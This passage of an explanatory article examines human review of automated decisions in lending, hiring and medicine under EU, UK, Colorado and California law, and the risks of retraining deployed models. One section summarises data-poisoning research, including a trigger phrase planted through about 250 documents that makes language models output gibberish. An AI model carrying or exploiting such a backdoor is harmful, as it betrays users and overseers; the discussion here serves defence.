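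An organisation can still leave a decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data are allowed only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

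Permanent human review keeps every decision outside the prohibition, provided that the reviewers really decide. Selective prediction does this only for cases deferred to a reviewer, so the organisation needs an exception for those the model decides alone. Active learning does not help, because the annotator has no part in the decision about the current applicant.

It is less clear how Article 22 applies to software that clears mammograms without a radiologist. The result is based on health data, but a court would have to decide whether sending a woman home without further tests affects her as significantly as a refused loan. Vara's CE mark does not settle this question, because it concerns the device's safety and performance.

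### A credit score that counts as a decision

A lender often buys its scores from a credit agency, which can make it hard to tell who decided on a loan. SCHUFA, a German agency, scored an applicant whom a lender then refused. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and some general information, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court of Justice was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how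 the agency had produced it.

The SCHUFA judgment complicates the distinction between gates and switches. Baum and Laux class an officer who must sign each refusal as a gate, but they acknowledge that their scheme cannot settle whether a score legally counts as a decision. After the judgment, a bank could have an officer sign every refusal and still depend on an automated decision that the agency made earlier. Permanent human review would avoid this only if the officers gave real weight to other information. The court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing on it "strongly".

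### Uber's reviewers

Courts have also examined what a reviewer must do. Drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud sued the company in Amsterdam. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases. A district court accepted this in 2021, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. The deactivations therefore fell under Article 22.

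The Dutch data protection authority later fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers, after a complaint involving 171 French drivers. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, describes how software temporarily deactivated accounts over suspected fraud and permanently deactivated some with low ratings. The authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition and had not told drivers that software was making these decisions. Uber is appealing. It says that people are now involved and that drivers can challenge a deactivation.

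Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were temporarily blocked. A later review may restore an account, but the decision to block it was still automated. The same problem arises when a lender refuses an application automatically and offers a review afterwards. Article 22 of the GDPR allows this only if one of its exceptions applies.

Hennis says that an organisation cannot contract out its human involvement, because the duty falls on whoever decides about the person, regardless of who built the model. This is good advice for a lender, but under SCHUFA the supplier of a score may also have duties of its own.

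### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems. These include many medical devices and systems that assess creditworthiness, decide who can receive public benefits or select job applicants. Article 14 requires providers, who develop the systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system where appropriate. Article 26 requires deployers, such as the lender or hospital that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

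These duties do not apply yet. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that the Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the main duties for credit, welfare and employment systems to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so a lender cannot wait until then to deal with its automatic refusals.

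Baum and Laux argue that the two articles require different things. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person in the decision chain, and a routine sign-off could satisfy its wording. Article 14 requires someone who is prepared and able to intervene effectively. Baum and Laux say this overseer need not take part in every decision, so effective oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than perfunctory approval of each decision under Article 22.

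The two articles differ most clearly in their wording. In practice, a bare signature may fail under both, because the Amsterdam judgment had already rejected a purely symbolic review. But the AI Act does treat a mandatory human decision as an additional requirement. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such requirement for credit scores.

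Article 14 therefore does not require a lender to use permanent human review, and such review is not enough by itself to comply. A reviewer who approves 500 files a day without the time or authority to disagree would not meet the standard. Selective prediction could meet it if someone monitors the cases the model decides on its own and can override decisions or stop the system. A random audit would help that person notice errors. Active learning alone does not give annotators the power to override decisions or stop the system.

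Baum and Laux also see a conflict when the same person takes part in decisions and oversees the decision process. A loan officer who signs every refusal is part of that process and may be reluctant to conclude that it works badly. Baum and Laux suggest that someone more independent should look at patterns across many decisions.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK took Article 22 into its own law and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". In judging this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

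The Act also lifts the general prohibition on letting software make significant decisions. An organisation no longer needs one of the old exceptions, but it must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Selective prediction with automatic refusals is therefore easier to run lawfully in the UK than in the EU, at least for ordinary credit data. Permanent human review avoids these duties if the reviewer's involvement is meaningful. Labelling data for a later model does not count as involvement in the current decision.

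Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights discussed this test in a September 2026 report. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and enough time to act on their view.

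The committee's recommendations are not law. If they became law, organisations might have to reconsider showing reviewers the model's answer first, because a reviewer with full authority to overrule a model can still lack the independence the committee describes. Schroeder's annotators were free to disagree with GPT-4, but they chose twice as many of its tags after seeing them.

### Colorado and the score a reviewer has seen

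Colorado does not require a person to take part before a decision takes effect. *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes duties when a system's output "materially influences" a decision in areas such as lending, employment, housing and insurance. To meet that test, the output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking applicants.

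The business must tell people that it uses such a system. If the outcome is adverse, the business must explain the system's role within 30 days. The person can then have incorrect data corrected and ask for "meaningful human review", which the business must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output.

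All three designs are therefore lawful in Colorado at the moment of decision, as long as the business meets its other duties, but none automatically exempts the business from the Act. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that the Act has no general exception for cases a person reviews. A lender that has a person review every application may still owe a refused applicant a second review if the model's score contributed to the refusal.

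The state's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes their presumption that a score or recommendation influenced the decision if the business reviewed it before or while deciding. Staney describes an example from the rules in which a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews each candidate and also looks at an AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's own review. An employer could not rebut the presumption if the manager just hired the top candidate on a ranked list.

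Useful evidence includes the reviewer's independent analysis of substantial information besides the AI's output, and proof that the reviewer had enough time, expertise and authority. An employer can also point to a decision that went against the AI's output, but this is weak evidence of good reviewing because overrides can add errors as well as correct them.

A successful rebuttal takes the decision outside the Act, so the applicant also loses the right to another review under it. That makes sense if the first review was thorough. The rule also gives businesses a reason to keep records of how people decide, although a detailed record does not prove that the decision was right.

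For decisions that remain covered, Staney writes that a business has ten days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to complete it, and that AI "may not assist" the reviewer. This restriction removes some of the influence that suggestions had in the experiments, but the reviewer may still know what the model decided. A business that declines to provide a review must justify the refusal with specific evidence. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists the possible harm to the consumer, the cost of review and the availability of qualified staff among the relevant factors.

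The Act leaves out much of what this subject covers. It exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees and, for most purposes, health-care providers covered by federal privacy law. It also excludes fraud prevention and limits its employment rules to relationships between employers and employees, so it might not cover a deactivation like those that led to Uber's fine. The Act lists public benefits as a covered area, but Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports the Department's position that the Act does not apply to state and local governments, which make many benefits decisions.

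### Limits on enforcement in Colorado

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and must usually first give a business 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected. The legislature set aside $46,190 for this work in the first year, assuming the Department would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time post. People who are unlawfully refused cannot sue under the Act itself, but they keep any rights they have under other laws, such as those against discrimination.

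A lawsuit has restricted enforcement further. xAI, an AI company, challenged Colorado's original AI law, and the federal Department of Justice intervened in the case. In April 2026 the court entered an agreed order that also covers the replacement Act. According to Legal 500, the attorney general cannot start an investigation or other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. If that is right, the attorney general could remain unable to pursue a violation from early January 2027 even if xAI later loses.

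The order does not strike down the Act. xAI had 28 days from the adoption of the rules to make its request, and Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) cautions that it is not guaranteed to do so. The rules also needed a formal opinion and publication before becoming final 20 days later.

Businesses had hoped for more time. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to the Department's plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Such a statement does not bind the Department later. A lender deciding how many reviewers to hire can tell what the rules require more easily than how likely they are to be enforced.

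### California's two sets of rules

Systems already in use must comply with California's regulations on automated decisions by 1 January 2027. The regulations apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), a person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The law firm Thompson Coburn reads this as ruling out approval by ticking a box.

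The regulations don't cover a business that has permanent human review of that quality, but Colorado law might. Under selective prediction, the regulations cover the cases the model decides but not those it defers to a person. Relabelling past cases doesn't change which decisions the regulations cover.

For covered decisions, a business must generally let people opt out of automation or appeal to someone who can overturn the result, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions decisions. An opt-out lets an applicant choose a human decision even when the model is confident, which ordinary deferral does not. Reviewers could then see the model's confident errors, but only if the people affected expect a problem and opt out.

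The regulations apply to consumer lending only in part. The National Law Review notes that they can cover credit scoring done without real human review. But the privacy law behind them exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, and this information includes much of what a consumer lender collects. The regulations also exclude smaller businesses that do not handle large amounts of personal data.

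A second California law, SB 947, is much stricter but covers only employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The National Law Review reports that employers may not discipline or dismiss someone based solely on an automated system's output once the law takes effect. A person must corroborate the output with other information, such as personnel records, and employers may use only systems whose output a reviewer can verify independently.

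SB 947 comes closest to requiring permanent human review, though only for decisions against the employee. An employer could probably let software close a case without action and send every proposed dismissal to a manager. Even a nearly perfect model could not dismiss anyone by itself, and a manager could not rely on its output without corroborating evidence.

### A lender with automatic refusals

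Suppose the invented lender's model decides 9,000 of the 10,000 applications by itself, approving 6,000 and refusing 3,000, and defers the other 1,000 to reviewers. The model makes 400 errors on those 9,000 cases, refusing 250 people who would have repaid and approving loans for 150 who default.

The main rules treat the three groups differently, leaving aside California's exemption for financial data:

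| Rule | 6,000 automatic approvals | 3,000 automatic refusals | 1,000 deferred cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Needs an exception | Needs an exception, usually with a route to human intervention | Outside the prohibition if the reviewer really decides |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | Effective oversight | Effective oversight | Effective oversight |
| UK Act of 2025 | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed with safeguards | Outside if involvement is meaningful |
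| Colorado Act | Notice; more duties if the terms are materially worse | Explanation and, where reasonable, human review on request | The same duties after a refusal, unless the lender shows that the score had no material influence |
| California regulations | Opt-out or human appeal | Opt-out or human appeal | Outside if the reviewer passes the three-part test |

Article 22 covers favourable decisions too, since a loan agreement has legal effects. But an applicant who receives the requested loan on ordinary terms has little reason to complain, and the lender can argue that an instant decision is necessary for the contract. The refusals are harder to defend because they harm the applicant straight away and, under this design, no person has looked at the file.

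The lender could argue that software has to refuse applicants because there are too many for people to assess. Under European guidance, automated sifting may be necessary for an employer with tens of thousands of job applications. But this lender already employs people to decide 1,000 cases, so it would have to explain why they could not also examine the refusals. The lender could instead rely on consent, but applicants must be able to withhold it without being put at a disadvantage. That probably means offering a human decision to anyone who asks for one in advance.

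Even with a valid exception, the lender has to provide human intervention afterwards. If 10% of refused applicants ask for it, reviewers receive 300 more cases. If the 250 people whom the model wrongly refused are no more likely to ask than the others, only about 25 of their cases would reach a person. The other 225 people would remain refused, even though the lender had met its duty to offer a review.

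A safer design under Article 22 would let the model approve loans on its own but never refuse them. Reviewers would examine all 3,000 proposed refusals before the lender sent any letters, bringing their total to 4,000 cases, compared with 10,000 under permanent human review. Vara's software has a similar limit, since it can clear a woman but not recall her.

The reviewers would still have to do more than sign off on the model's decisions. In this example, 2,750 of the 3,000 proposed refusals are correct, so even perfect reviewers would agree with the model about 92% of the time. A regulator could not conclude from that figure alone that the reviewers were approving refusals without checking them. If they agreed 99.9% of the time, they would have reversed only three refusals, and the lender would need to explain how they had missed nearly all of the 250 incorrect ones.

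Hiding the score from reviewers on the 1,000 deferred cases would make it easier to show that they decided independently. In Colorado it might also avoid the presumption, which depends on the business having reviewed the output. But according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), an output can also have a material influence if a business uses it to filter or organise the information people consider. The Act exempts tools that only route cases, but this lender's model also refuses applicants.

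### Why labelling does not cure a refusal

Suppose the lender instead keeps its automatic refusals and has people label 300 of them, chosen at random, for retraining. They should find about 25 mistakes. The next model may then refuse fewer good applicants, but the new labels don't get those 25 people loans. The legal question for their applications is who took part in the decision, and no person had taken part when they were refused.

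Baum and Laux class delayed review with live intervention if the reviewer can still change the outcome, as when a system holds its decisions until a person has reviewed the whole batch. A lender could therefore hold each day's refusals overnight, have reviewers make the final decisions, and use those decisions as training labels.

Labelling a sample before the letters go out would not be enough either. If reviewers examine 300 of the 3,000 proposed refusals, a person has taken part in those 300 decisions, but software alone has refused the other 2,700 people. The lender could reopen the files of the 25 applicants it found afterwards, which would help them even though the original refusals were automated. To find the remaining 225, someone would have to look at the unlabelled files. Retraining the model and rerunning it on those files might identify some of them, but the new answers would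 also come from software, and in some fields the new model would need approval before use.

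## Retraining a model in use: documented failures and approval rules

When a hospital or regulator approves a model, it relies on tests of that model. Retraining produces a different model, which may decide some cases differently, and nobody has tested or approved those decisions. This is the main safety argument against active learning in a live system. A lender that retrains every week would run 52 models a year, each with its own errors. Vara updated its models during PRAIM, so the study's results come from a mix of versions.

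A model that is never retrained can also get worse, because the data it receives changes. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets from four industries and found that performance declined over time in 91% of cases. Retraining is not always the best response. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) followed seven models for nine years after their development. The models still ranked patients about as well as before, but increasingly overestimated the risk of kidney injury. A hospital could correct that by adjusting the scores, a much smaller change than training a new model.

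The safety argument applies to releasing an untested model, not to collecting labels or training on them. A lender could retrain every night while keeping the approved model in use. The tests it should run before a release depend on how retraining can go wrong.

### Labels that the model has influenced

Suppose a hospital's model predicts which patients will die without extra treatment, and alerts doctors when the risk is above 20%. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 similar patients, 300 would die untreated, a risk of 30%. The model alerts doctors to all 1,000, and treatment halves the deaths to 150. The hospital then retrains the model on these outcomes. The new model estimates the risk for such patients at 15%, so it stops alerting doctors, and 300 patients die in the next period. If the hospital then retrains the model on that period alone, the alerts resume.

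Every label in this example is correct. The model fails because the labels show what happened after treatment, while the doctors need to know what would happen without it.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this kind of feedback using records of 130,000 critical-care admissions. They set a mortality model to detect 90% of deaths. After one retraining on data that its own alerts had affected, its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged) fell by between 9% and 39%, depending on how often doctors followed the alerts and how well the treatment worked. A mortality model also lost between 8% and 15% of specificity when it was trained after the hospital had introduced a different model, for kidney injury. Because the interventions were simulated, the results show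 how large the effect could be, not how often it occurs in hospitals.

Repeated retraining can settle on a stable model instead of cycling. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) prove that this happens for suitably smooth losses if the data respond weakly enough to the model's predictions, though the stable model may not be the best one available.

Developers could better separate the two effects if they recorded which patients received an alert and what treatment followed. Withholding alerts from a random group of patients would separate the effects most clearly, but it would be hard to justify if the alerts save lives.

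A model's suggestions can also influence which labels annotators choose, as GPT-4's did in Schroeder's experiment. A model retrained on those labels would learn the mistakes that annotators copied from the suggestions.

### A better model that makes a team worse

An update can raise average accuracy and still introduce errors on cases the old model got right. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that this can make a person and a model less accurate together, because the person has learned from experience when to trust the old model. They measure the compatibility of an update as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

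$$C(h_1, h_2) = \frac{\text{cases that both } h_1 \text{ and } h_2 \text{ get right}}{\text{cases that } h_1 \text{ gets right}}$$

Suppose the invented lender's new model makes 600 errors per 10,000 applications instead of 800. It corrects 500 of the old errors and makes 300 new ones. The old model was right on 9,200 applications, and the new model is also right on 8,900 of those, so the compatibility score is 8,900/9,200, or about 97%.

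Now suppose that the lender uses permanent human review, and its reviewers know the old model's weak spots well enough to catch 60% of its errors. They miss 320. The new model's 300 remaining old errors are in the same weak spots, where reviewers still catch 60% and miss 120. But the 300 new errors are in files that reviewers have learned to pass quickly. If they catch only 10% of these, they miss 270. The total rises from 320 missed errors to 390, even though the model itself improved. (This leaves out any correct decisions the reviewers wrongly reverse.)

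Bansal and colleagues tested standard training methods on predictions of reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, and found that the methods did not reliably produce compatible updates. They propose adding a penalty for new errors. If ℓ is the ordinary loss, the loss on one training case becomes

$$\ell(h_2(x), y) + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[h_1(x)=y]\,\ell(h_2(x), y)$$

With λ = 1, a mistake on a case the old model got right counts twice. A higher λ makes the update more compatible with the old model but usually less accurate. Developers should set λ carefully, because a model that preserves every old success may be unable to correct errors in a group the old model performed badly on.

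This kind of failure matters most under permanent review. Under selective prediction, reviewers' habits cannot affect the cases the model accepts, but the threshold can cause problems in those cases.

### A threshold from the old model

A score of 0.90 from the new model may correspond to a different accuracy than the same score from the old one. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared an older and a newer type of image classifier on CIFAR-100. The newer network cut the error rate from 45% to 31%, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 17 percentage points, compared with 5 for the older network. Retraining the same design on a few more labels would probably change the scores less than this change of design did. In Chatrath's clinical audits, almost equally accurate agents needed very different amounts of review,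 which suggests that the problem remains in 2026 models.

In the lender's case, suppose the new model makes 600 errors but is more confident than the old one:

| | Cases deferred | Model's errors on accepted cases | Selective risk | Reviewers' errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, threshold 0.90 | 1,000 | 400 | 4.4% | 50 | 450 |
| New model, threshold 0.90 | 400 | 450 | 4.7% | 20 | 470 |
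| New model, threshold 0.95 | 1,000 | 250 | 2.8% | 50 | 300 |

If the lender keeps the old threshold, the better model produces more errors than the one it replaced and defers fewer cases to reviewers. A manager might take the drop in deferrals as evidence that the update worked. With a new threshold, the same model cuts errors by a third.

### Mistaken and malicious labels

Random labelling mistakes partly cancel out, but consistent ones do not. Consistent mistakes are a greater risk for types of case that are rare in the archive, such as applicants who work for delivery apps. If one reviewer misunderstands how these applicants report their income and supplies 40 of the first 50 labels, the next model will learn that misunderstanding. Active learning may make this worse by selecting these cases for labelling. A second person labelling a sample independently would reveal many such mistakes,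 unless both had the same faulty training.

An attacker can also corrupt the training data without controlling any annotators. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked a filter that learned from its users' email. They filled spam messages with ordinary words. The messages entered the training data correctly labelled as spam, so the filter learned to associate those words with spam. It then blocked so much legitimate email that it became useless, even though the attack messages made up only 1% of the training data.

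Something similar could happen in lending if a group of fraudsters took out small loans using the same type of false payslip and repaid them all. The labels would correctly record the loans as repaid, and a model retrained on them might then approve much larger loans on the same type of payslip.

False cases may corrupt a model even if they are a tiny share of the archive. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 malicious documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase, although the largest model trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. A credit model is very different, so the number 250 does not carry over, but the result is a reason to doubt that a large archive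 is enough protection by itself.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence. They trained the filter with and without a suspicious message, and rejected the message if it made the filter noticeably worse on known cases. The defence works only if the known cases include the kind the attacker wants to affect. A test set without falsified payslips would not reveal that the new model accepts them.

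### Approving changes to a medical device in advance

In the US, a manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a medical device. Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, it can instead ask the FDA to authorise planned changes in advance. The FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), describes a plan with three parts: a description of the changes, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and its summary of the current version lists the same three parts.

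The FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends that a plan for changing a device contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. These could include retraining on new data to improve performance, provided that the data come from the intended patients and the same type of input. They could also include support for a new make of scanner, or authorisation for a particular group of patients once there is enough data on them. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, so a plan for mammography software could cover retraining on new mammograms, but not a new use in diagnosing lung disease.

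For each change, the manufacturer must explain how it will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and carry out the update. It sets the acceptance criteria before it sees the new model's results. Test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites, so scans that a query rule selects for training cannot also be used for testing.

The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. The manufacturer likely needs a new submission before releasing a significant change that the plan does not cover, or before skipping part of the plan's method. Selling the device without that submission would generally break the law, and the FDA could seek to seize it. The manufacturer may choose not to release a planned change. Amending the plan usually requires another submission, which stops a company from loosening the criteria after a new model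 fails them.

The FDA says it will also consider plans for models that update automatically, but it regards these plans as more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit how far an automatic update can go. For active learning, manufacturers would probably get approval more easily for manual releases, where people check each new model against the criteria.

If each release is allowed to lose half a percentage point of sensitivity compared with the last one, ten releases could lose five points. The manufacturer can avoid this by comparing each new model with the version the FDA originally authorised. Similarly, when a company seeks clearance for a new device because it resembles an existing one, the law requires a comparison with the existing device as it was before any changes under its plan, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version.

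### Substantial modification in the AI Act

Under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications.

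So retraining does not automatically require a new assessment. A lender's provider could document in advance how it will choose labels, which tests a new model must pass and how far performance may vary. It is less clear whether a model that developers retrain offline twice a year "continues to learn" under Article 43(4). But the definition in Article 3(23) leads to much the same result, because it excludes changes the provider has already planned.

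The advance check is weaker than the FDA's for most of the decisions discussed here, because providers of credit, welfare and employment systems assess their own compliance without an outside body. A lender that buys a model and substantially modifies it can become its legal provider under Article 25, and must then do the assessment itself.

Article 15 also addresses two of the failures above. If a system continues to learn, paragraph 4 requires its developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Paragraph 5 requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. Like the Act's oversight duties, these rules do not yet apply to high-risk systems.

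### What replaced the older US bank guidance

For 15 years, American banks followed SR 11-7, a supervisory letter on model risk. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models (*Model Risk Management*, 2026).

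The new guidance covers traditional statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it would include the lender's credit model. Regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They say validation generally happens before a model's first use, and that its timing and frequency depend partly on how often and how much the model changes. This leaves a bank to judge how thoroughly to validate a retrained version. If a bank has to use a model before validation is complete, the Federal Reserve suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

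The guidance is not enforceable by itself. Regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the change as a shift towards a more flexible, principles-based approach. A bank can therefore no longer cite SR 11-7 as a current reason to test every update, but it has the same practical reasons to do so.

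In November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for AI, aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out. This framework creates no new requirements either. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if updates change its behaviour. A vendor may make such updates without the bank's knowledge. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that the OCC suggests a bank document a system's purpose, including which actions require review or abstention, before deployment and again after a material change.

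### A release process for the lender

The lender can keep its approved model in use while it prepares the next one. It first collects labels from deferred cases, cases the query rule selects and random audits. For each label, it records who supplied it and which model was running at the time. It sets some of the random cases aside for testing before anyone trains on them. Developers then train a candidate offline, where it cannot affect applicants.

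Developers test a candidate model on two sets of cases. The first set is fixed and shows whether the candidate gets cases wrong that earlier versions handled correctly. It should include rare groups and known frauds. Developers who try dozens of candidates on this set will eventually find one that passes by luck, so they need a second set of recent, randomly chosen cases, which also reflects changes in the applicants.

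Suppose the lender has 2,000 recent random cases with reliable answers. The old model gets 160 wrong and the candidate gets 120 wrong. The candidate corrects 100 of the old model's errors but makes 60 new ones. The error rate falls by two percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 3.2). This is good evidence that the candidate is better on average, but someone should still read the 60 files with new errors. If the sample contains only 100 self-employed applicants, a rise from six errors to ten among them could easily be chance, so the lender would need more labels from that group.

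Next comes a silent run, in which the candidate and the old model both score every new application, but only the old model's answers are used. Over 10,000 applications, the two models would disagree on about 800, which are the ones most worth examining. A silent run can quickly reveal a missing data field or a sudden rise in refusals. It will not reveal errors that both models make, and it cannot show how reviewers will respond to the candidate or how its decisions will affect later labels. It may also take a year or more for repayments to show which answers were right.

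The lender then chooses a new threshold using held-out labels from randomly chosen cases, and checks that its reviewers have time for the cases the model would defer. If reviewers see the model's answers, managers should tell them which kinds of case have changed. The lender could first use the model for a random tenth of applicants, to limit the harm from any problems the silent run missed.

The lender should keep the old model ready, together with its old threshold. In the earlier example, running the old model with the new threshold of 0.95 could overwhelm reviewers with deferrals. The lender also needs to decide in advance what would trigger a return to the old model, such as a certain error rate in the random audit. Switching back does not reverse decisions the new model has already made, so the lender needs to record which version made each decision. National Law Review's *OCC Issues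 AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* similarly advises banks to plan for systems that run but give wrong answers, and to test how they would recover and compensate customers.

### Between releases

With this process, active learning updates the model only after approval, perhaps two or four times a year, and the model defers uncertain cases to reviewers between updates. If delivery workers start to apply in large numbers, reviewers can decide the applications for which the current model has low confidence, while random audits are used to find errors it makes with high confidence.

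The lender can respond before the next release by raising the threshold. This is a safer emergency change than retraining because the model's answers stay the same and it decides fewer cases alone, so the number of its errors that take effect without review cannot go up. Reviewers' time limits how far the threshold can be raised, and overloaded reviewers may make more errors themselves.

While the new model waits for approval, the old one leaves 450 errors per batch, compared with 300 for the new model with its new threshold, so each batch of delay adds 150 errors. But suppose a bad update would leave 1,500 errors per batch until someone noticed, 1,050 more than the old model. If the tests catch every bad update, and a bad release would go unnoticed for as long as the tests take, skipping them reduces expected errors only if fewer than one retrained model in eight is bad. A lender that has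 never tested its retrained models cannot know whether its own rate is below that.

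## Arguments about accountability

A lender's records can show which model refused an applicant, but someone still has to answer for the refusal by explaining it and, if it was wrong, reversing it, compensating the applicant and preventing a repeat. One person rarely has the knowledge, authority and money to do all of this, and each human-in-the-loop design puts different people in a position to do some of it.

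### A named person for every refusal

Refusing someone a loan or a benefit can do serious harm, so supporters of permanent human review argue that the organisation owes the applicant reasons, a chance to raise unusual facts and someone who will answer for the result. They conclude that a person should decide every case, because only a person can provide these things.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Huq (2020) rejects a general right to a human decision, though he retells a story that seems to support one. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq writes mainly about the state, but much of his reasoning applies to a lender too.

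Huq notes that human officials often give no reasons. The US Supreme Court, for example, typically does not explain why it declines to hear a case. He also argues that a model rests on the reasons its designers had for choosing its data and its goal. But a good reason for running background checks in general would not have explained why the check on Taylor was wrong. A human reviewer could have explained the error to her only after examining her file. Even then, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) note in *Humans in the Loop*, scholars dispute how far the reasons people give are rationalisations after the fact.

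Some critics object that a model judges people by statistics about others rather than as individuals. Huq replies that a model can use information about the individual, and that people also rely on generalisations. A reviewer who reads the same form as the model and never phones the applicants gives two people with identical forms no more individual treatment than the model does.

Huq mainly objects that adding a person can increase the total number of errors. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more discretion. Differences between judges then grew sharply, and in some places nearly doubled. Huq also cites studies in which probation officers' changes to risk assessments made them less accurate. The probation studies are better evidence because there is no correct sentence to compare a judge's with, so the sentencing figures show only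 inconsistency. The judges also gained discretion over every sentence, a much broader power than correcting a mistake someone has pointed out.

### Appeals instead of universal review

Permanent human review does not guarantee an applicant a hearing, because the reviewer may sign a refusal without hearing from the applicant. A hearing is also possible without permanent review. Taylor needed someone to listen after the refusal. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules for whole systems. In *How AI can Learn from the Law*, Cohen, Babic and Gerke (2023) propose bringing in human experts only on appeal.

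Huq doubts that appeals would help much. He expects money, knowledge and social class to predict who appeals, and he expects reviewers to believe some people who were correctly refused.

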